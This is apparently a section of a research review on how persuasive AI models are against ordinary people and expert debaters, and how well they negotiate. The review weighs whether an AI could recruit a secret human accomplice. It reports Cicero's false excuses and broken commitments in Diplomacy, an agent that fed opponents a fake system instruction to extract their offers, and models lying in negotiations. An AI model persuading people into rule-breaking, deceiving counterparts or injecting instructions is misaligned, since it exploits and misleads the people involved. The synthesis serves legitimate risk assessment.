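The flattening has a mundane explanation. Small models often wrote garbled text, strayed off topic or argued for the wrong side. Once the researchers allowed for these basic failures, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. Neither of the two largest models was significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. Both already avoided these mistakes, so a bigger model couldn't have improved on them in that way. But a 200-word message also leaves little room for skill, because the writer can't answer an objection or try a different approach.

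### What changed when the models could reply

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) combined three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The models had two to ten turns to persuade each participant, and conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants could leave after two turns and still receive their full fee, so most seem to have found the discussion interesting enough to continue.

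The researchers also had some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained among GPT-4o's participants. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But that study was smaller, and a three-point difference is easy to miss without a large sample.

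The table lists what each change added to the average effect in the UK experiments.

| Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in initial training | +1.59 |
| Conversation instead of a written message | +2.94 (GPT-4o), +3.60 (GPT-4.5) |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion | +2.32 (open models), +0.63 (commercial models) |
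| Training on past persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Giving the model personal details | +0.43 |

Size here means training computation, which depends on both a model's number of parameters and the amount of text it learns from. The relationship was again logarithmic, but it showed no sign of levelling off over the range tested, which covered more than four orders of magnitude.

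The 1.59-point figure covers two groups of models with different results. The researchers gave one group, all open models, identical conversational training, and for these models each tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 points. For models that companies had post-trained by their own methods, the estimated gain was 0.32 points, with an uncertainty range of −1.18 to 1.85. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.76 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) or Grok 3 (9.05), although both of those models are thought to be considerably larger.

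### Why post-training can outweigh size

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, yet the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computation, a developer would need about 160 times as much to gain 3.5 points from size alone. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed between the versions, so the comparison suggests how much post-training may matter but not how it works.

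The researchers' own post-training experiments are more informative. They first trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which made almost no difference. They then used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will shift the other person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of an open model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

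The small model improved without learning anything new about politics, because it could already write the better replies and had only lacked a good way to choose them. If the persuasiveness of its replies follows a bell curve, the best of 12 will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above a typical reply, and the best of 20 only about 1.9. The benefit depends on how much the replies vary, since choosing among 12 near-identical drafts gains almost nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the method may have helped commercial models less because their replies are more consistent to begin with.

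Initial training largely determines what a model can write, while post-training affects which of those things it does write. A model can therefore have a great deal of persuasive ability that its ordinary replies don't reveal. This makes persuasiveness harder to forecast from size, because a developer can change the post-training in months without building a larger model. People with modest resources can also post-train an open model further, outside the control of the company that made it.

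But the method needs a lot of feedback. Tens of thousands of paid participants reported their views on a policy before and after a conversation. Nobody has a comparable collection of conversations in which officials were asked to sign an emergency order. A reward model trained on opinion surveys might help with such a request, or it might pick the wrong reply.

### Facts did more than personal details

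The researchers also varied the instructions, telling some models only to be as persuasive as they could and giving others one of several strategies from research on persuasion. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the simple instruction. Moral reframing, which fits the argument to the listener's values, did worse than the simple instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views at length.

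Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation between the experimental conditions. This matters for the bottleneck assumption because producing facts quickly takes much less understanding of other minds than sensing what worries somebody, so an AI with fairly ordinary social intelligence could do well on this test.

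A model does at least have to argue for a position to be persuasive. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that models instructed to argue one side shifted attitudes by more than 10 points relative to models that conversed naturally, which had no detectable persuasive effect.

Personal details added little to the models' persuasiveness. In the UK experiments, some models received the participant's starting opinion and reasons for holding it. Others also had training or a reward model that used details such as age, education and party. Each method added less than one point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had also found no significant advantage when GPT-4 tailored single messages to their readers.

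*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) nevertheless calls personalisation "a decisive factor". It relies on the 900-participant GPT-4 debate experiment that critics of Narayanan and Kapoor also cite. GPT-4 with personal details had 81.2% higher odds of persuading an opponent than a human without them, but that comparison changes both the persuader and the information. The UK experiments compared models with and without the details, which is a much better test of what the details add. Neither design tested an assistant with long-term access to someone's private information, such as three years of their email.

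### The cost in accuracy

The most persuasive models also made more inaccurate claims. Hackenburg's team used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings broadly matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. That version was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor.

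The researchers then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive choices of model, training and instructions. The average effect was 15.9 points, and among people who initially disagreed it was 26.5. These conversations contained about 22 factual claims each. Nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate, which is six or seven per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

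The evidence suggests that lying did not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that false claims appear because a model that must keep producing facts eventually runs out of reliable ones. If so, the falsehoods are mostly a by-product, and a future model with better knowledge might be just as persuasive with fewer errors.

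### Seven newer models

The largest of these models were dated by the end of 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven later models on 19,145 people in two experiments, in August and November 2025. The experiments covered only two issues: raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents.

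Their main results count people who support a position instead of averaging ratings on a 0 to 100 scale, so the numbers aren't comparable with those from the UK. Someone who goes from neutral to mild agreement counts in full, but someone who goes from strong to mild disagreement doesn't count.

On immigration, the August models raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign-style video with a human advocate raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the models raised support by 13.6 points. A fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used an earlier experiment to estimate the video's effect at 5.9 points. That experiment, which used an older Claude model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so AI may have become more persuasive than humans since then. But the chatbots typically had seven turns, while the videos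 lasted a minute at most.

The November results, as percentage-point increases in the share of people taking the model's side, were:

| Model | Simple instruction | Told to use information | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Claude ranks first and Grok last in the combined column, as in August. These averages are imprecise because the effects varied so much between issues and sides of the argument. The gap is clearer on the minimum wage alone, where Claude gained 16.7 points and Grok 10.7, each with a standard error of 1.4.

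The ranking also depends on the instructions. With the simple instruction, GPT-5 ranks above Claude. Telling GPT-5 to use information nearly halved its persuasive effect, and the same instruction gave no advantage on average across all the models. But Chen and colleagues had copied its wording from the UK experiments, where it was the most successful instruction.

Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in the conversations. When given the simple instruction, GPT-5 was unusually likely to urge people to take action, such as signing a petition. These appeals were associated with larger changes of opinion, but citing sources and numbers was not. However, a model may urge action mainly when the other person already sounds convinced, so the appeals could be a result of persuasion rather than its cause. The UK study covered far more issues and people, while Chen and colleagues tested newer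 models. The safest reading is that facts helped many of the earlier models persuade people and that no single instruction works best for every model.

It is unclear whether the newer models tested in November were more persuasive than the August ones. A direct comparison would mislead, because in November the models always argued against the participant's existing view, which they hadn't done in August. Grok 4 took part both times, so it can serve as a rough baseline. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok grew from 3.2 points to 6.0, and GPT went from 1.0 point behind Grok to 3.8 ahead. Both changes are within the margin of error, and a single low result for Grok by chance in November could have produced them.

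### An average of old and new models

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 results from seven studies that compared AI directly with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, AI and humans were about equally persuasive. AI's advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

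The studies tested models ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and five of the 12 results come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in order of date, the early ones showed humans to be somewhat more persuasive than AI. The later ones brought the running average difference to about zero, slightly in AI's favor.

A running average like this changes slowly because it includes all the old results, so it can stay near zero even when the trend is rising. Suppose, hypothetically, that six early results averaged −0.10 and six equally weighted later ones averaged +0.14. The overall average would be 0.02, even though AI had gone from behind to ahead.

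Better models may not fully explain the rise. The later studies more often let the AI hold a conversation, and the UK experiments show how much that alone can add. Hölbling and colleagues found GPT-3 more persuasive than GPT-4 after adjusting for format and subject. This is probably weak evidence about GPT-3, because with only 12 results to explain, a statistical model with that many factors can fit chance variation as easily as real patterns.

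Their search also ended in May 2025, so it missed the later experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Parity between AI and humans is therefore a reasonable summary of the older evidence but a poor guide to newer systems.

### How far ahead the curves reach

The UK experiments imply a fairly modest gain from size alone: 100 times the computation of the largest models then available would add about 3.2 points in a short political conversation. Nobody has measured how persuasiveness rises with the effort a developer puts into post-training, so the next jump could be half a point or ten. The newest models in any of these experiments date from November 2025, and the results can't be assumed to hold for later ones.

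The agreement scale stops at 100, which limits the size of the effect a study can measure. If people's average agreement before a conversation is 45, even a perfect persuader can't raise it by more than 55 points, and someone who starts at 90 can move only ten. The researchers chose issues with moderate support partly for this reason, and the largest estimated effects are still below the limit. But any curve of this kind must eventually flatten, and near the top of the scale it would do so even if the persuaders were still getting better.

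Like other experiments with rating scales, these don't show whether people would do something that required a sacrifice. They were also too short to show how persuasion works over a longer time. A model with no advantage in a 200-word message might have a large one after six months of daily conversation, or people might tire of it within two weeks.

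## AI against expert human persuaders, and the source of its advantage

An AI that beats a control group, or a one-minute campaign video, may still be less persuasive than a professional. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which human and AI persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data so they couldn't pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. Three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy proposals, such as raising the state pension age, and the fourth measured donations to charity. Nobody told the people being persuaded whether they were typing to a person or an AI.

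### Debaters, canvassers and a tournament

To find skilled opponents for the AI, the researchers ran a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against it. Of those invited, 87 took part. The researchers also recruited 132 ordinary people online as a baseline.

The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which ten proposals every group would argue for, and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The best persuader in each of these two groups won £1,000.

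After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also look up what the AI would have said in their place at any point.

| Persuader | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
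| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI | about 13.9 | |

AI's effect varied slightly between experiments, so the two columns don't add up to exactly 13.9. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more factual claims but were only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could be due to chance.

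These are averages, which could hide one brilliant persuader, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people. None came out ahead of AI. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points. Because nobody had enough conversations for a precise score, the method pulls each person's score towards the group's average, which could make a brilliant persuader look ordinary. But without that adjustment, only three scores were significantly above AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance alone. There was probably no brilliant persuader among the 275, though there may be one elsewhere.

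Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

### AI at human speed

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The second experiment added a constrained AI that had to keep its replies to about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one.

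Models don't reliably write 51 words when asked to, so the researchers adjusted the requested length every day. The new target was (E − pM) / (1 − p), where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of conversations already collected. For example, if a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, the next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. Averaging 45 words in the remaining conversations would bring its overall average to 51.

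Limiting AI to human length and speed cut its lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People talked to the constrained AI for just as many turns, so early departures don't explain the lost lead. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

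This is good evidence that AI won because it could say more, but weaker evidence that facts in particular made the difference, because a 51-word limit also leaves less room to answer objections and express sympathy. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, but their ratings of how well the partner understood them also fell, by about 7.

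The number of checkable claims doesn't fully explain the results either. The constrained AI made more than twice as many as the coached debaters, who made four or five per conversation, but it was only about as persuasive. Total length fits the results better. Multiplying average turns by average words per turn gives roughly 330 words per conversation for the constrained AI and 290 for the coached debaters, against about 1,900 for the AI at full speed. Either the amount of argument matters more than the number of facts in it, or champion debaters persuade more with each fact.

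Volume also explains only AI's lead over coached champions. When AI used no more words than a person would, it was still as persuasive as the champions and about twice as persuasive as an ordinary person, so something other than volume must account for that.

### A pound for Save the Children

For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After a typed conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. In the first version of the paper, AI raised donations by 17.2 percentage points of the bonus compared with a control group that had a neutral chat, and the canvassers raised them by 6.4. In the revised version, the figures are 21.3 and 6.6, so AI raised about 21p more per person than the neutral chat, more than three times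 the canvassers' effect.

Linch thinks the paper overstates this result, because gifts of less than a pound may reveal little about real donations. AppcoUK's record supports this criticism, since its canvassers had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, who gave about £36.50 each of their own money. In the study, the canvassers also typed, which is not how most canvassing works.

Volume may not explain the donations. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 people, AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Instructing the AI to give information about the issue was among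 the best strategies for changing opinions, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. A strategy that combined all the others raised it most, by 23.7 points.

The petition experiments also showed that AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. People who already support a cause may need encouragement to act more than they need additional facts.

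In the donation experiment, the researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve, so information may have helped. But they didn't include a slowed-down AI, so nobody can tell how much of the gap in donations came from volume.

### Why people rated the AI as more empathetic

Participants' ratings of their partners in the donation experiment are the best evidence that AI's advantage comes from more than volume. Participants found the AI more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. They also rated it higher on all seven persuasion techniques that the researchers asked about, although its instructions covered only one. The two largest gaps were for helping people form a definite plan to give (15 points) and building up from small commitments to bigger ones (12.6 points).

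This could mean that the AI chose good techniques unprompted, as a skilled fundraiser would. It could also mean that people who have just been persuaded think well of everything about the persuader. The AI won on all 14 questions, including those about techniques it wasn't instructed to use, which fits the second explanation at least as well.

Length might raise empathy ratings too, since people tend to rate longer replies as more empathetic whatever they contain (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). But length can't be the whole explanation. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 Turbo and people with a background in psychology replied to people who had asked for support on Reddit. Both sets of replies averaged 234 words, and readers still rated the AI's as more empathetic, by 4.18 to 3.71.

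Most of the AI replies followed a template. They restated the problem, told the writer that their feelings were understandable, and then gave advice and information, often repeating the sequence. A version of this template matched 83% to 90% of the replies from the models tested, while people's replies varied more. Following a template that people like is a kind of social skill, but it requires little insight into the particular person. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, similarly found that some models beat the average human on perceived empathy, mostly through warm and fluent style. People drew more on context and used a wider range of strategies.

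Seeming warm doesn't necessarily make an AI more persuasive, either. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people to decide on a flood-defence budget for an imaginary city. Experts recommended the budget, and an AI assistant then argued against it using the same prepared arguments with everyone. A neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Adding warmth made it less persuasive, as did explaining things in terms of the person's job or hobbies, but an assistant that did both was about as persuasive as the neutral one. In every version, most of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it. The warmth consisted of greetings, praise and emojis, so the experiment is a better test of superficial friendliness than of rapport.

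### How well AI understands other minds

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. If AI persuades people by understanding them, it should do well on tests of theory of mind and of the related ability to recognise emotions.

AI does very well on some of these tests. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests. In these tests, the test-taker reads short stories and picks the most likely feeling or the wisest response. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests when psychologists first tried them out.

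Language models do worse when people hide what they feel. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* that none of nine models, including GPT-5, identified more than 38.33% of hidden emotions in English. In one case, a senior employee called a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying why, and the colleague replied, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labeled the colleague as hurt, but the expected answer was dissatisfied. That answer is debatable, but the models made the same kind of mistake repeatedly. GPT-5 was among the best at naming emotions, but when the researchers compared the models' emotional conversations, it came eighth of nine in English and last in Chinese. It tended to offer brief sympathy and then a list of solutions.

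Neither kind of test requires the model to change anyone's mind. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that a persuader can win only by understanding the other player, the target. The game has three proposals and nine facts about them. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target initially prefers C and would prefer B if it knew all nine facts. It will choose A only if it learns two particular facts and does not learn two others. The persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and cares about, then reveal the facts that favor A and withhold the ones that don't.

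Talking more doesn't help here. If a persuader reveals facts at random *n* times, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of having mentioned both helpful ones once the harmful ones are avoided. Each extra fact mentioned lowers the first chance and raises the second. Mentioning six facts is the best compromise, but it wins only 7.5% of the time.

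Moore and colleagues compared people with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, as persuaders. The first target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, gave no information unless asked, and always made the best choice given the information it had. Later targets were people, first playing an assigned role and then acting on their own values. In half the games, the persuader could see the target's information and preferences. The table gives the share of games that each persuader won.

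| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Visible | 65% | 22% |
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| People playing a role | Visible | 66% | 35% |
| People playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own values | Visible | 94% | 54% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |

Against the program, o3 was excellent when it could see the target's mental state and no better than chance when it had to discover it. It told the program about twice as many facts as human persuaders did and asked fewer questions. The same habits worked on real people. When people were playing a role and their knowledge was hidden, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game and still won about half its games. Some of these figures are uncertain because o3 played only 18 and 23 games in the last two conditions where it appears, and its lead over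 human persuaders was not statistically significant when the target's mental state was hidden. But o3 clearly persuaded people far more often than it persuaded the program.

People are easier to persuade than the program. They volunteer what they care about, may go along with a choice that has no downside for them, and can change their values, which the program can't. Human persuaders also took advantage of this. Moore and colleagues checked what these persuaders had told role-playing targets whose knowledge was hidden, and found that it would have convinced the program in only 2% of games. People can plan around what another person knows and wants when they have to, but they mostly don't, so it would be odd to insist that an AI must do so before it can persuade anyone.

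Newer models may have less trouble. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could create beliefs in others without talking, for example by sending a character out of a room before moving an object. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though its results varied more between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception. All the models, like the human participants, were worse at creating false beliefs than true ones.

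*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo et al., 2026) tested six models, including the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. In a scheduling problem with five people and partly private calendars, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out everyone's beliefs perfectly but used them to make the best plan in only 67.9% of matched cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the best plan every time. In a household task where models could explore and send messages to learn more, Claude, Gemini and GPT-6.1 Sol all succeeded more than 90% of the time. This suggests that o3's failure was not a permanent limit of language models. However, the characters in these tasks were there to cooperate, and none was trying to hide anything from the model.

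### Trust, loyalty and secrecy

The skill premise, that AI systems can't move people far enough, is false for opinions on public policy in a short typed conversation, unless "far enough" means further than champion debaters can move them. An AI can evidently persuade people without the social skill a person would need to do as well, so signs of weak social intelligence, such as missing hidden emotions or asking too few questions, are poor evidence that it is unpersuasive.

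An advantage in volume should help most where there is a lot to say. There are hundreds of relevant facts about the state pension age, but few about why a particular engineer should break a rule tonight, and she probably knows most of them. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. A suspicious engineer will also say little about herself, which puts the AI in a position similar to the one where o3 did worst. And if the AI asks her to keep a secret, a long written argument gives her more to check and more to show her manager.

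The AI would also lose much of its speed if it had to speak. At an ordinary talking pace, a 294-word reply takes about two minutes, and few people would listen to several of those without interrupting. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that a speaking AI changed people's minds, but the study had only 24 participants and no human persuaders for comparison. People might do better against AI aloud or face to face, where rapport may count for more. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research that gives this limited support. Political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and skilled listening in video conversations made them no more persuasive.

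Most of AI's persuasive effect did not last. In a follow-up in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared. A short-lived effect could be enough if an AI only needed someone to open a door, but an AI that needed an accomplice to stay loyal for a year would have to keep persuading that person, and a single conversation doesn't test whether it could.

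## How well AI systems negotiate

An accomplice who stays loyal for a year usually wants something in return, so an AI that needed one would have to negotiate as well as persuade. In a negotiation, unlike in the persuasion experiments, the other side has its own interests, can walk away from poor terms, and may remember a broken promise the next time.

### Scoring a bargain

Suppose Maria is selling a van. A dealer has offered her £4,000, so that is her reservation price, the lowest price she would accept from anyone else. Tom could buy a similar van elsewhere for £5,000, so that is his reservation price, the most he would pay Maria. The bargaining zone is the range between the two, where a deal leaves both better off than no deal. If Tom could buy a similar van elsewhere for £3,900, there would be no zone, and both should walk away.

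The surplus is the total the two gain from a deal, here £1,000. If they agree on £4,600, Maria gains £600, or 60% of the surplus, and Tom gains the other 40%. Researchers can calculate these shares because they assign the reservation prices themselves, whereas in an ordinary sale each side tries to hide its own.

Bargainers can also make the surplus bigger. Say Tom would pay £300 extra to have the van delivered, and delivery would cost Maria £100.

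| | £4,600, no delivery | £4,750 with delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's gain | £600 (60%) | £650 (54%) |
| Tom's gain | £400 (40%) | £550 (46%) |
| Surplus | £1,000 | £1,200 |

Both gain from adding delivery, although Maria's share falls. A bargainer's share therefore measures skill well when they are negotiating only the price, but it can mislead when they can trade several terms.

### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

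In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete to conquer Europe. They make private agreements, then write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. The rules don't require anyone to keep a promise. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an AI system that played the game by exchanging typed messages with people.

Cicero combined a planning program with a language model. The planner used the board and the conversations so far to predict what each player would do. It then chose moves that would do well against the predicted moves while staying fairly close to how people play. The language model, trained on messages from human games, wrote messages to fit the plan, such as a request for support in an attack. Filters then removed messages that made no sense or would have harmed Cicero's position.

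Meta reported in *Science* that Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Meta said it had trained Cicero to be largely honest, and Cicero's messages were meant to match its plans at the time. But the plan could change before the next move, so Cicero could make a sincere promise and then break it. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, argues that Cicero also made at least one commitment it never intended to keep. In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes and then told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The excuse was false, but it may not have been a ploy to win trust, because a model trained on people's messages might produce such an excuse without any plan behind it.

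*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) reports on about two dozen more games, with over 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed people by relying on strategy, but it seems to have been weak at deception and persuasion. This counts against the bottleneck assumption, since an AI with limited social skill won at a game famous for its alliances. However, armies in Diplomacy always obey orders, so good tactics can make up for weak alliances more easily than they could in a real conspiracy.

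### What warmth and dominance won

In February 2025, Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at MIT held a tournament in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents negotiated with each other over 180,000 times. They bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. All the agents used the same model, so the tournament compared instructions and could not show whether stronger models beat weaker ones.

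The researchers used GPT-4.5 to rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), the first version of their paper, reports that warm agents reached more deals. Dominant agents earned more points in the deals they reached but created less value together with the other side. One agent, told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning, did badly because its opponents kept walking away.

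Warmth worked best when combined with some self-interest. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called Therapist 2.0, which was instructed to build rapport above all else, then use everything it learned to get the most out of the deal. It did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value. These results are correlations, though, and people who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways. Curhan also expects warmth to matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it has to put up with rudeness.

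The overall winner, NegoMate, wrote out its goals, limits and likely trade-offs before each negotiation. It closed 81% of its deals, and its opponents rated it among the best agents to deal with. Another agent, Inject+Voss, claimed the most value by sending its opponents a fake system instruction to list three offers, from opening to final, with a promise that the answers would stay hidden. The opponents often gave up the information, though a person would probably have recognised the trick. They rated Inject+Voss in the bottom 4% of agents to deal with, which would be a serious handicap for it if they met again.

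### Markets where agents trade for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let AI agents trade the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had a budget of $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then bargained without further human input. In the market whose deals the employees actually carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

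In two parallel simulated markets, the researchers randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to negotiate for them. Opus, the stronger model, gained at Haiku's expense. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

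The people represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A person can evidently lose a negotiation without resenting it, which would help an AI keep dealing with the same people.

Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had asked for in their interviews. *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which agents traded books, also found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. In the MIT tournament, however, instructions made a large difference. The most likely explanation is that a detailed procedure for preparing and making offers affects results far more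 than a general request to "negotiate hard".

The more capable model in a negotiation doesn't always get the larger share. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained with a seller who didn't. The strongest models created 98.9% of the maximum surplus, compared with 91.0% for the weakest, before counting the cost of delay. When models from the same company met, the more capable one generally got the larger share. This pattern didn't hold between models from different companies. Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' models, the worst result of any top model.

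### AI against trained people

The best direct test against people is in *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026). MBA students at the end of a negotiation course had up to six rounds of typed messages to reach a deal with GPT-5. Both sides had private reservation values.

In 68 sessions of a property sale where only the price was negotiable, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus and the students took 39.7%. On Maria's van, that would be the difference between selling for £4,603 and £4,397. In 40 sessions of a job negotiation with several terms, the students took 53.8% and GPT-5 took 46.2%, but a gap that small could easily be chance. The students had also just received coaching on this type of negotiation, and GPT-5 had extra software to help it track the discussion and plan.

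GPT-5 was therefore better than trained students at haggling over a price and about as good as them at negotiating a more complicated deal. Its lead was much smaller than AI's lead in the persuasion experiments. A person with a reservation price can refuse to go below it, however many facts the AI supplies.

*PieArena* also examined honesty in negotiations between models. AI judges found that Gemini 3 Pro lied in about 40% of cases and Grok 4 in about 11%. Models tended to get a slightly larger share of the surplus when they lied more than their opponent (about two percentage points for a typical difference in lying), and a smaller share, by about the same amount, when they had a better reputation than their opponent. But these were single encounters, so a bad reputation could not hurt a model in later negotiations.

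### No clean curve across generations

Newer models negotiate better than the models of 2023, but nobody has clearly shown how negotiating skill changes with scale. Researchers would have to test successive models in the same negotiations against comparable opponents, preferably people. The existing studies use different games, and their models differ in training as well as size.

Larger models seem to negotiate better than smaller ones in the same family. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 bargain over cars, electronics and houses. The larger ones got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

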